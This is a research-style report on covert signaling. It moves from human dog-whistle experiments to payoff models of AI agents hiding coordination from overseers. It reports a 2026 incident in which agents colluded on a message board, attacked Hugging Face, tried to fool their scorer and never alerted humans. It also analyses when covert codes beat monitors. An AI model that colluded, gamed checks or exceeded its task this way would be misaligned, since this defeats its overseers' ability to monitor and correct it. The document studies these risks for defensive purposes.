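To get exact predictions for their experiment, van der Does and colleagues wrote a small model. A speaker addresses n people, of whom a share d belongs to the out-group. (In the previous section d was the cost of being disliked. Here that cost is c.) R is again the reception probability of an overt signal. For a covert signal it is r_I among in-group members and the lower r_O among out-group members. In-group members who perceive the signal like it, which earns the speaker b each, and out-group members who perceive it dislike it, which costs her c each. On top of a fixed payment, she can expect

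- from an overt signal: R[(1 − d)nb − dnc]
- from a covert signal: r_I(1 − d)nb − r_O·dnc

The researchers estimated R = 0.8, r_I = 0.6 and r_O = 0.5 from how often participants liked and disliked the tweets. With ten listeners and b = 1 cent, the overt signal earns 8(1 − d) − 8dc and the covert one 6(1 − d) − 5dc. Going covert therefore gives up 2(1 − d) cents in likes and saves 3dc cents in dislikes. It pays better when

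d > 2 / (2 + 3c),

which is 40% of the audience if a dislike costs one cent and about 57% if it costs half a cent. The table gives the expected payoffs, in cents, for the audiences in the experiment.

| Out-group members among 10 listeners | Overt, c = 1 | Covert, c = 1 | Overt, c = 0.5 | Covert, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 5.15 |
| **4** | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| **6** | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
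| **9** | −6.4 | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.65 |

If opponents never noticed covert signals, as the 2018 model assumes, the thresholds would fall to 20% and 33%. So covert signals can still beat overt ones when half the opponents notice them, but in fewer audiences.

In many of the cases in the table where the covert signal does better, however, it still loses, only less than the overt one. Someone who said nothing would earn zero, which beats both kinds of signal in the bottom row. If silence is an option, covert signaling is the best choice only when the out-group makes up between 40% and 55% of the audience at the higher cost, or between 57% and 71% at the lower one. The model compares only the two kinds of signal, and the paper suggests that future versions include the decision whether to signal at all.

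### What 481 people shared

The participants first said whether they liked, disliked or felt neutral about each of the 80 tweets. They then saw the 40 tweets from their own side and chose which to share with an audience of ten other participants. They earned a cent for each audience member who had liked most of the tweets they shared, and lost either half a cent or a full cent for each one who had disliked most of them. Each person played eight rounds, one for every combination of the two penalties with one, four, six or nine out-group members in the audience. The out-group members were from the other side of politics for 243 participants, and from the same side but more radical or more moderate for the other 238.

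People shifted toward covert tweets when their audience included more political opponents. Going from one opponent to nine raised the number of covert tweets by 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99), holding fixed the total number of tweets a person shared. The bigger change was that people shared less. Their total fell by 5.38 tweets (4.72 to 6.04), as they mostly dropped overt tweets and kept a few covert ones. The model predicts that everyone will switch completely at the threshold, but most people shared a mixture. Those who shifted in the predicted direction earned higher bonuses.

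Participants also varied in ways the averages don't show. When badly outnumbered, some radicals shared almost nothing but covert tweets, while others shared relatively few. Moderates tended to change their behavior abruptly when the number of opponents rose from four to six.

When the whole audience was on the participant's own side, its composition made no difference. The data were about 43 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. This doesn't seem to me

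 to count heavily against the theory, because people generally liked even the overt tweets from their own side. A speaker who faces little dislike has little reason to hide anything.

The second prediction had less support. Doubling the cost of a dislike had no significant effect, and the data were about 17 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. In another version of their abstract, van der Does and colleagues report that participants adjusted to the cost as well as to the audience, but the published results don't support this. The test was weak because doubling the cost could add at most 20 cents to a participant's losses. People outside the laboratory can have much more at stake. The paper mentions a group of anti-Trump women in rural Texas who met in secret to talk politics because they feared for their businesses and marriages.

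### Hiding, or just toning it down?

The participants didn't write the tweets, and nobody told them which ones were covert. Van der Does and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't establish intent on either side, and that participants may have been maximizing their bonuses without caring about signaling an identity. A participant who chose the mildest tweets to avoid trouble would often have chosen covert ones.

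The payoff model can't rule this out either. Suppose that in-group and out-group members were equally likely to perceive the "covert" signal, with r_I = r_O = 0.6. The signal would then be equally faint to both groups. Yet with c = 1 it would still yield a higher payoff than the overt signal whenever opponents made up more than half of the audience, because a speaker facing mostly opponents does better if fewer people notice her. The shift toward covert tweets shows that people adapt to a hostile audience, but it is weaker evidence that they exploit knowledge that only insiders have.

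The estimated gap was small in any case, 60% for in-group members against 50% for out-group members, so these tweets hardly fit the definition of a covert signal. This may be partly because of how the researchers chose the tweets. They looked for tweets whose signal was missed by moderates on the tweet author's own side, then tested them on opponents, including the extreme partisans they had expected to recognize the signal.

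Dislike is also an imperfect measure of whether somebody noticed the signal. Readers may dislike a tweet just because it doesn't look like something from their own side, which would make r_O too high, or they may understand it and not mind, which would make r_O too low. Van der Does and colleagues conclude that covertness is probably a matter of degree, and that even members of the same group know different parts of its vocabulary.

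Participants also couldn't choose to signal something other than their politics. Someone facing nine political opponents might prefer to mention a hobby or a hometown that some of them share. *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies* models people who can signal several aspects of identity at once, and finds that a small group inside a larger one can develop signals that the larger group doesn't need to learn.

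### A hymn in a campaign speech

Experiments on political speeches come closer to the classic dog whistle, because researchers can change a single phrase and compare audiences. One experiment used Bush's phrase "wonder-working power", which comes from a hymn that Pentecostals tend to know. In May 2006, 402 Pentecostals watched a fictional candidate for Congress give a short speech about compassion. The last sentence contained either Bush's phrase, an openly religious appeal or no religious language. A religiously diverse national sample judged the same candidate, and both groups answered on scales from 1 to 5.

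| | Coded phrase | Open religious appeal | No religious language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentecostals: first impression** | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| **Pentecostals: likelihood of voting for him** | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| **National sample: first impression** | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
| **National sample: likelihood of voting for him** | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

The results roughly match the theory's prediction. Both religious versions made a better impression on Pentecostals than the plain one. In the national sample, the open appeal lowered voting support for the candidate by 0.32 points, and the coded phrase lowered it by 0.14. The people who reacted badly to the open appeal were mainly those who thought politicians already talked too much about religion, and whether they were Christian mattered less. That fits the models, in which a signal alienates people who want something different from the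 speaker.

In the models, a covert signal reaches fewer insiders than an overt one, but the coded phrase did at least as well among Pentecostals as the open appeal. This is probably because the Pentecostal figures leave out people who didn't recognize the phrase, which amounts to setting r_I at 1. With those people included, the effect on first impressions remained, but the effect on voting (already marginal, at p = 0.06) was no longer statistically significant.

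### Racial appeals that everyone can hear

Most experiments on coded appeals concern race in American politics, and they usually test a somewhat different idea. According to the standard theory, a subtle racial cue sways white voters only as long as they don't notice it, and an open one backfires because they reject it as racist. A cue that nobody notices isn't a covert signal, but the experiments are still relevant because they test whether open appeals backfire, and covert signaling has an advantage only if speaking openly hurts the speaker.

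The older evidence supported that view, at least for white listeners. In *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't*, only oblique references to race activated white participants' resentment of other groups. Explicit references most reliably led Black participants to connect an issue to their racial identity. The effect of oblique references on them depended on whether the references evoked negative images of Black people. So the same words can affect two audiences differently even when neither is decoding a message.

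In two experiments on white Americans' views of welfare and gun control, however, Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer had some participants read a message with subtle racial cues and others an overtly racist one. In one experiment, the overt message consisted of statements about food stamps from the American Freedom Party, while a control group read a senator's complaints about "global warming alarmists", according to Brown University's website (2019). The subtle cues most consistently moved white liberals with high levels of racial resentment, Wetts explains in Talking Points Memo. The same group also responded most strongly to the overt message, although participants overwhelmingly agreed that it was offensive.

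Wetts and Willer hadn't predicted this, and Wetts says it needs further study. She guesses that conservatives showed little effect because they had already heard such arguments from conservative news sources. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) supports this result with survey experiments from before Trump's rise and after his victory, in which the standard theory always failed for anti-Black appeals.

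If open appeals no longer backfire, politicians have less need for coded ones. But Wetts and Willer measured opinions about policies, while the models are about the harm a message does to its sender's reputation. A message can change a reader's view of food stamps and still make him think less of whoever wrote it.

### When outsiders understand and mind less

A coded phrase can also be useful when outsiders understand it. UW News' *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024) describes a study in which University of Washington psychologists Clara Wilkins and Marah Al-Kire and their colleagues asked white and Black Christians about a politician who was concerned about bias against Christians. Both groups thought he would be more willing to fight for white people than a comparison politician would be, and both found him less offensive than one who complained of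 bias against white people.

Black Christians also expected him to be less willing to fight for Black people. Al-Kire says they recognized the dog whistle and assumed politicians were using it strategically.

In the payoff model, this phrase seems to lower c, the speaker's loss for each opponent who notices, more than it lowers r_O, the chance that an opponent notices. Either change helps the speaker, but the difference matters to an overseer, who could learn to flag a phrase that outsiders recognize and tolerate. Wilkins and Al-Kire couldn't show intent either, and Al-Kire thinks a politician as religious as Mike Pence probably does mean to talk about bias against Christians.

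People can learn some associations by following the news, without belonging to any particular circle. In *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang found that attacks on elites can activate hostility toward minorities. They attribute this to how often politicians combine the two themes in public.

Asking people what the words mean is a more direct way to find out who understands a code. *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) draws on a Swedish survey in which 900 people replaced a suspect word in a sentence with other words that kept the meaning. For *återvandring* ("re-migration"), a respondent might give the literal sense, people choosing to move back, or the hidden one, "deportation". Coders then sorted the answers. This avoids the trouble with likes and dislikes, since people can report a hidden meaning whether or not they approve of it. It still misses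 respondents who know the hidden meaning but prefer not to write it down.

Boholm and colleagues used the answers to follow three such words through two Swedish discussion forums from 2010 to 2024. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant current, and Familjeliv is mostly about family life. For each quarter, they measured how closely the contexts of each word matched its hidden meaning. Changes on Flashback helped predict later changes on Familjeliv, but not the other way around, which suggests that coded uses spread from the more radical forum to the milder one. The evidence is thin for some words, since "globalist" appeared only 122 times on Familjeliv, compared with more than 31,000 times on Flashback. Still, the finding fits the history of "Let's go Brandon", which began as a coded insult to Joe Biden and was soon understood by people outside the original in-group.

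## What carries over from human groups to AI agents?

Most parts of the human models have a counterpart among AI agents, though some fit better than others. The people in the tweet experiment could lose a few cents if the wrong listener understood them. An AI agent that signals to a teammate may lose its task or permissions, or be shut down, if the overseer notices, and it can't look for a friendlier audience.

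| In the human models | Among AI agents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar people work together better** | Agents share training or a goal | Shared training doesn't guarantee a shared goal |
| **Dislike makes joint work harder** | An overseer corrects, restricts or shuts down an agent | The penalty comes from outside the team |
| **Forced choice of partners** | A developer assigns agents to a team | Agents may still choose whom to ask for help |
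| **Out-group listeners sometimes notice** | An overseer reads every message | The overseer may also see what the agents do and how they reason |

The out-group changes the most when the model is applied to AI agents. In the model of Smaldino and colleagues, listeners stay generous under forced choice because they may have to work with people they dislike. An overseer never has to work with the agents whose messages it reads. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) models its overseers on regulators and market surveillance teams, and gives them no stake in the reward the other agents are working for. How suspicious such an overseer is depends on its designers and on how much false alarms hurt them, so the share of churlish behavior, α, doesn't settle at an equilibrium as it does among people.

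### One partner and one overseer

Van der Does and colleagues wrote their payoff model for an audience of n people, a share d of them from the out-group. One partner and one overseer make an audience of two, with d = 1/2. Let B be the agent's benefit if the partner reads the signal, and C the penalty if the overseer does. The agent can then expect

- from an overt signal: R·B − R·C
- from a covert signal: r_I·B − r_O·C
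- from silence: 0

The covert signal beats the overt one when (R − r_O)C exceeds (R − r_I)B. It beats silence only when r_I·B exceeds r_O·C.

This adaptation is this report's own illustration. The reception probabilities come from the tweet experiment and may be very different from those of an AI system, and the values of B and C are invented. With R = 0.8, r_I = 0.6, r_O = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 10, the overt signal earns 0.8 − 8 = −7.2, the covert signal earns 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, and silence earns 0. The agent therefore does best to stay silent, though comparing only the two kinds of signal would predict covert signaling.

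At these reception probabilities, a covert signal is the best choice only if C is between about 0.67 and 1.2, meaning the penalty is roughly as large as the benefit. The range widens quickly if the overseer is worse at reading covert signals.

| Overseer's chance of reading a covert signal (r_O) | Covert is best when C is between |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.67 and 1.2 |
| **0.05** | 0.27 and 12 |
| **0.005** | 0.25 and 120 |

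Below each range the agent should signal openly, and above it the agent should say nothing. Better detection always makes covert signals less attractive, but heavier penalties can make them more attractive. For example, if r_O is 0.05 and the developer raises C from 0.2 to 10, the agent switches from open messages, which the overseer would usually have read, to covert ones, which the overseer usually misses. The agent would fall silent only if C were above 12.

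Suppose the overseer distrusts agents by default, like the churlish listeners in the 2018 model, and penalizes an agent with probability α even when it has read no signal. A silent agent then has an expected penalty of αC, and a covert signal adds only r_O(1 − α)C. With C = 10 and r_O back at 0.5, covert signaling beats silence once α passes 0.88, and overt signaling beats both once α passes about 0.93, because an agent that expects to be shut down whatever it does has little to lose by signaling. Smaldino and colleagues similarly found that churlish listeners make overt signaling more advantageous among people.

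An overseer could instead distrust messages and flag any phrase that looks odd. That raises r_O even if the overseer doesn't understand the signal, but it also raises α, because innocent agents write odd phrases too. Van der Does and colleagues want future experiments on people to separate this kind of distrust from understanding of the signal.

### Recognizing a partner and agreeing on a plan

In the 2018 model, finding a similar partner is enough because similar pairs work better together. AI agents that share a goal may still have to settle who does what, and if several plans would work equally well, they face Lewis's lantern problem again. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) treats finding a partner as a separate problem that comes before any joint action. The agents in that study looked for partners because the experimenters had given them that aim.

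A single phrase can convey "I am one of you", but a plan usually takes several messages, and each one gives the overseer another chance to detect it. Suppose a plan takes five covert messages, and the partner must read all of them while the overseer needs to read only one. If the partner reads each message with probability r_I = 0.6 and the overseer with probability r_O = 0.05, the plan gets through 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and the overseer catches something 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The agent should then send the messages only if C is below about a third of B, compared with 12 times B for a single message. A partner who can ask for a repeat would do better than this, but the exchange would take more messages.

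In the best-documented case of AI agents coordinating without being asked to, they needed a great many messages to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It intended the agents to work alone, but they found a shared place to leave messages, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and roughly 700 in the attack. In less than a week, the agents posted some 37,000 messages with information or ideas, 19,000 with questions or requests, and nearly 4,000 to coordinate their work. They assigned tasks and announced holds and vetoes, but still sometimes overwrote each other's work.

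Most of these messages were overt. They were terse and full of jargon, but their meaning was not hidden, and the agents relied on nobody else looking where they left them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had not been running its monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the payoff example, partner and overseer are equally likely to read an overt message. On the message board, partners were likely to read one and the overseer's chance of doing so was close to zero, so an agent had nothing to gain by being subtle.

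### Copies of one model

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% of another, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it couldn't rule out a few from other models. In the human model, this means s was close to 1, where people gain least from identity signals. The agents seem not to have needed such signals. When they found the board, they were typically delighted to find other agents, called them "peers", and often joined a team without much deliberation.

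The agents needed to be able to tell one another apart. On July 13, one agent noticed that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign important messages so that readers could check who had sent them. Human groups have this problem too, but people can usually recognize each other by face or voice.

Copies may also understand each other without having settled on a convention. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to leave out context a reader would need. It suggests the agents may already have shared that context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, similarity raises r_I without requiring anything more from the sender, but it may also raise r_O if the overseer is another copy.

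Copies may even coordinate without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) discusses an old argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player facing a near-copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but two copies could end up with the same plan without it, because the same training may have given them the same habits.

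If two copies would coordinate anyway with probability t, silence is worth more than zero, and a covert signal adds only r_I(1 − t)B. With t = 0.9 and r_I = 0.6, it adds 0.06B. Even if an overseer reads only 5% of covert signals, signaling stops being worthwhile once the penalty reaches 1.2 times the benefit, compared with 12 times when t = 0. The more alike the agents are, the less an overseer can expect to learn from their messages, even though they may still be coordinating.

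### What would an agent gain?

The benefit, B, was a cent in the tweet experiment and a better partner in the 2018 model. It is much less clear what B would be for AI agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) points out that colluding didn't obviously leave the agents in the Hugging Face incident better off, except by the goals that OpenAI's tests had set them. It therefore identifies collusion by the harm to other agents or outside parties, as the platform's operator defines it. That is sensible for an overseer, who has to act on harm whatever the reason for it, but it doesn't help predict when agents will collude, because that depends on whether they benefit from coordinating.

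Ordinary feedback can push agents to act like colluders without anyone asking for collusion. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that work together for ten episodes, each doing a task and then checking the other's work. The rule is to reject the work unless the checker has read the complete log of how the other agent did it. But the agents can send each other no more than a thousand characters, far too few for a complete log, so neither can ever read one. An agent that follows the rule rejects correct work, learns that its verdict was wrong, and then goes through the same thing the next time. The feedback pushes it to accept its partner's work unseen, as colluding checkers would. Neither agent has to signal anything, because there is only one obvious way to cooperate.

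The July incident also began with tasks that many agents couldn't complete honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and used a language model to tag what they wanted. It tagged 97 as wanting access to or information about the program that scored their work, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several tags, and METR had no time to inspect the tagging closely.

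For most of these agents, then, B was probably the passing score they hoped for. Their work could not have improved their scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make. The payoff example depends on the B and C an agent expects, and the agent can be badly wrong about both.

Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as a strategy. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. METR noticed no free-riding, and it found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because others would learn from the result. One of them reasoned that it had almost no chance of succeeding anyway. In the 2018 model, this behavior would die out, because a strategy spreads only if the people who use it earn more than others.

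Smaldino and colleagues left open whether people inherit their strategies or copy them from successful neighbors, and warned that such details would matter in any real system. Training an AI model differs from both. A scorer assigns the reward, and each update changes the model behind every future copy. One copy can fail its task to help the others without making that tendency any rarer. A tendency that earned reward in one setting can also appear in another. OpenAI trains agents to work together on some tasks, and believes that the unauthorized communication started as a generalization from that training. Its more severe forms became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

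The penalty is different too. When neighbors shun someone for what she said, others can learn from her example. Shutting down an agent doesn't change the underlying model, so the next copy will behave the same way unless it has reason to expect a shutdown. A developer can instead train the model not to send the signals that the overseer catches. But this training doesn't directly discourage the signals that the overseer misses, and if those are the ones that remain, r_O falls.

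### Is covert coordination likely?

Hammond and colleagues give several reasons to take collusion between AI systems seriously. Systems that learn can discover that collusion benefits them even if no developer intended it. After German gas stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. (Prices alone can sustain this kind of coordination, so the example is better evidence of motive than of signaling.) Collusion may also be easier for AI agents than for firms. Each firm in a cartel is tempted to undercut the rest, but agents whose goals are all misaligned in the same direction may share a goal. Hammond and colleagues worry about collusion because many AI safety plans use one system to check another and assume that the two won't cooperate.

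In the Hugging Face incident, over 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack soon took part, and agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. A person who hints at an unpopular opinion risks being reported by a listener, whereas these agents faced almost no such risk from each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misalignment may be correlated across instances of a model. If it is, an agent willing to collude can expect its copies to be willing as well.

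However, Hammond and colleagues conceded in 2025 that most work on AI collusion was either speculative or confined to simple settings. The incident took place in a more complex setting, but an unusual one, with reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and agents that could keep going for days. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Their tendency to communicate might not fall as far. Some agents also read the board and refused to take part.

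There is even less evidence that the agents wanted to hide what they were saying from people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at length about fooling the scorer, but only rarely and weakly about escaping human notice. This finding is somewhat uncertain because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and instances of that model had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule out that it had.

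The case for expecting agents to coordinate without being asked is therefore much stronger than the case for expecting them to use covert signals. In the payoff example, plain messages are best while nobody is reading, and silence is best under an overseer that recognizes covert signals well and can impose a heavy penalty. Covert signals are best when an overseer reads everything and punishes open coordination but seldom recognizes them. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. That makes open coordination riskier for agents, so much more now depends on how well such monitors recognize covert signals.

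## How can agents come to share a convention that nobody gave them?

Paul Revere and Colonel Conant agreed on their lantern code in person, before anyone was watching the steeple. Agents whose overseer reads every message can't do that, because the overseer would read the agreement too. They would have to develop a convention by practicing with each other, share one because they had the same training, or learn one when a developer trains them together for reward.

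A convention that arises in one of these ways may baffle outsiders even if secrecy played no part in its origin. Most patients can't read the abbreviations in a doctor's notes, but doctors would keep using them even if every patient could. Thieves, by contrast, have to replace a slang word once the police know it. To tell the two kinds of convention apart, one can ask whether the convention would have survived if outsiders had understood it.

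### Practicing on each other

The naming game is a simple model of how a population can settle on a word without a leader. At each step, two agents meet at random, and one says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. Each successful exchange removes competing words, until the whole population shares a single word, even though agents only interact in pairs.

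Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of this game. In each encounter, two agents from a population of 24 simultaneously chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five encounters but was not told about the wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

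The groups still agreed on a letter. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one letter was dominant by about round 15, counting rounds for the population as a whole. The older Llama 2 took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agreed about as fast on the same measure, and agents also reached agreement when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

Some letters won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each about equally often, but the groups favored M.

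| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| **Llama 2** | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The bias came from how agents responded to their history. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. After two failures, however, they treated the letters differently. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. As more agents played M, it succeeded more often, which made it more popular still. A developer who tested agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have seen this coming. (The evidence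 for Claude is weaker, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.)

The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the group had already settled on one letter and a committed minority always played the other. Experiments with people have put the tipping point, the size of minority needed to switch the group, at about a quarter of the group. Among the models it ranged from zero to two thirds, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. One committed agent in 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 population from Q to M.

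These models are now old, and every population consisted of copies of one model. The conventions were also open, since anyone who watched a few rounds could have seen which letter was winning. An obscure letter had no advantage over a familiar one.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Moltbook, a Reddit-like platform for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents there. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that the agents converged on norms specific to their communities and enforced them.

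The agents may not have developed these norms on their own. Moltbook supplies instruction files, and *Form Without Function* (2026) criticizes two earlier studies of the platform for not tracing what agents did back to those files. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions an ongoing debate about how many accounts were really agents and how much people were involved. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the agents were mostly imitating, in a shallow way, how people behave online. If so, they may have brought their norms with them from human forums.

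The signatures that some agents added to important messages in the Hugging Face incident are a clearer example. The agents had an obvious reason to sign, and the signatures would have worked just as well if OpenAI had been reading the messages.

### What stands out to a copy

Agents that have never met can still make the same choice if one option stands out to all of them. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked as well if both people went there.

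*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models lists of options that earlier researchers had shown to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each group's score reflects how often two random members chose the same option, scaled so that random choice gives about 1. The models were grouped into families, meaning models from one developer that share a design or training lineage. In the Amsterdam test, when told simply to pick an option, people scored 1.12, the Llama family 2.02 and Alibaba's Qwen family 1.77. Telling them to coordinate raised people's score by 0.73, to 1.85, but raised Llama's by only 0.22, to 2.24, and Qwen's by only 0.15, to 1.92.

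So people coordinated mainly through deliberate effort, while the models were already alike before they tried to coordinate. Mixing models from different families lowered their scores. Letting OpenAI's open models reason for longer didn't help and sometimes lowered scores, because the models settled on an arbitrary rule, such as picking the first item on a list that the experimenters had shuffled.

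The models' focal points sometimes differed from people's. When people were asked to guess which year a partner would choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most chose 2000. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number on the list. A human overseer who saw two agents choose 1979 might not know why, even though neither agent was hiding anything.

A shared leaning can also give a sender and receiver a code they never discussed. In an invented example, training leaves every copy of a model 90% likely to favor the same one of Revere's two lantern codes. Two copies will then choose matching codes with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on the first night. If the leaning is only 60%, the figure drops to 52%, hardly better than chance. An overseer that is another copy would guess the code as well as the receiver does, but an overseer with different training, like the British officer in the street,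 would still have even odds.

### Habits that pass through unrelated data

Common training can do more than supply focal points. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues lists of numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers, then fine-tune (train a little further) an existing "student" model on what remains. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

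In Cloud and colleagues' work, the preference passed between models with the same base model but not between models with different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more complicated traits between models with matching base models. One student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions and improved from 27% to 60% at counting letters. Another trained on number sequences from a teacher that habitually cheated at chess, and it then tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%.

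Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an unstable channel. They found that it vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model instead of a small add-on, and that it depended on giving the student the instructions it had trained under. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time with those instructions and 13% of the time without them.

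Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they fine-tuned all of a small model. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They counted how often a student favored the animal more than every control did. The controls were students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
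|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | 97% | 35.3 |
| **Same starting weights, data in a different order** | 47% | 6.0 |
| **Different starting weights and data order** | 19% | 0.8 |
| **Different architecture** | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for Pythia, a family of small open models, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. Transfer does occur between models that start from different weights, but it is much weaker than between models that start from the same ones, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. This still contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights because the student needs the same internal structures that turned the teacher's preference into particular numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is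 Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models, as one would expect if the effect between models with different starting weights is usually too small to notice.

The advantage of a shared starting point may apply only when the student learns from text. When Tang and colleagues instead trained students on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so this data was more closely related to animals than the numbers were.

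Subliminal learning could pass on the receiver's half of a convention, although it isn't signaling in the sense used so far. The student changes because a developer trains it, not because it reads a message and acts on it, and the teacher gains nothing. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Its rule has the form "if you see this, do that", like a receiver's rule in a signaling game. For a working convention, another model would need the matching sender's rule, which Dubiński and colleagues didn't test.

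The number sequences look innocent because researchers filtered out everything else. The teacher got no feedback on which sequences passed, so its numbers were opaque by accident. If a developer repeatedly retrained the teacher to produce data that passed the filter, the filter would begin to shape how the teacher wrote.

### When reward changes the language

Developers can also train agents together and reward them for succeeding as a team. Research on emergent communication starts with neural networks whose messages have no meaning. Boldt and Mortensen (2024) describe the usual setup, Lewis's signaling game, in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*. A sender sees an object and produces a string of symbols, and a receiver uses the string to pick that object out of several. The reward for a correct choice adjusts both networks, and over many trials the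 strings come to mean something.

Agents that already write English start with a shared convention, but a reward for success alone gives them no reason to keep it. If the sender starts using "red" for large objects and the receiver adjusts, they score as well as before. Researchers call this departure from ordinary usage language drift. Penalizing every word would also push the agents to drop whatever the partner can do without, including explanations that an overseer might need. Neither reward depends on whether an outsider understands, so the agents would drift in the same way if nobody were reading.

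How far this happens with today's models is a separate empirical question. Boldt and Mortensen's review excludes systems that learned their language from human text. It only briefly mentions work that trains agents together to improve their use of human language, for example by giving them pictures to talk about.

The need to teach newcomers may also limit drift. Boldt and Mortensen point to mathematical models, experiments with people and tests with neural networks in which languages became more regular when each generation learned them imperfectly from the last. A code that newcomers must learn would therefore tend to be one that an attentive overseer could learn too. This limit would not apply to a fixed pair of agents, which has no newcomers to teach.

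Selection for secrecy begins when being understood puts the agents at a disadvantage. Suppose that 100 teams have each developed a code for arranging something their developer forbids, and that an overseer can read 90 of these codes. The developer retrains those 90 teams, but each develops a new code, which again has a 10% chance of being unreadable. After one round of retraining, 19 teams have codes the overseer can't read. After ten rounds, about 69 do, even though no agent has tried to hide anything.

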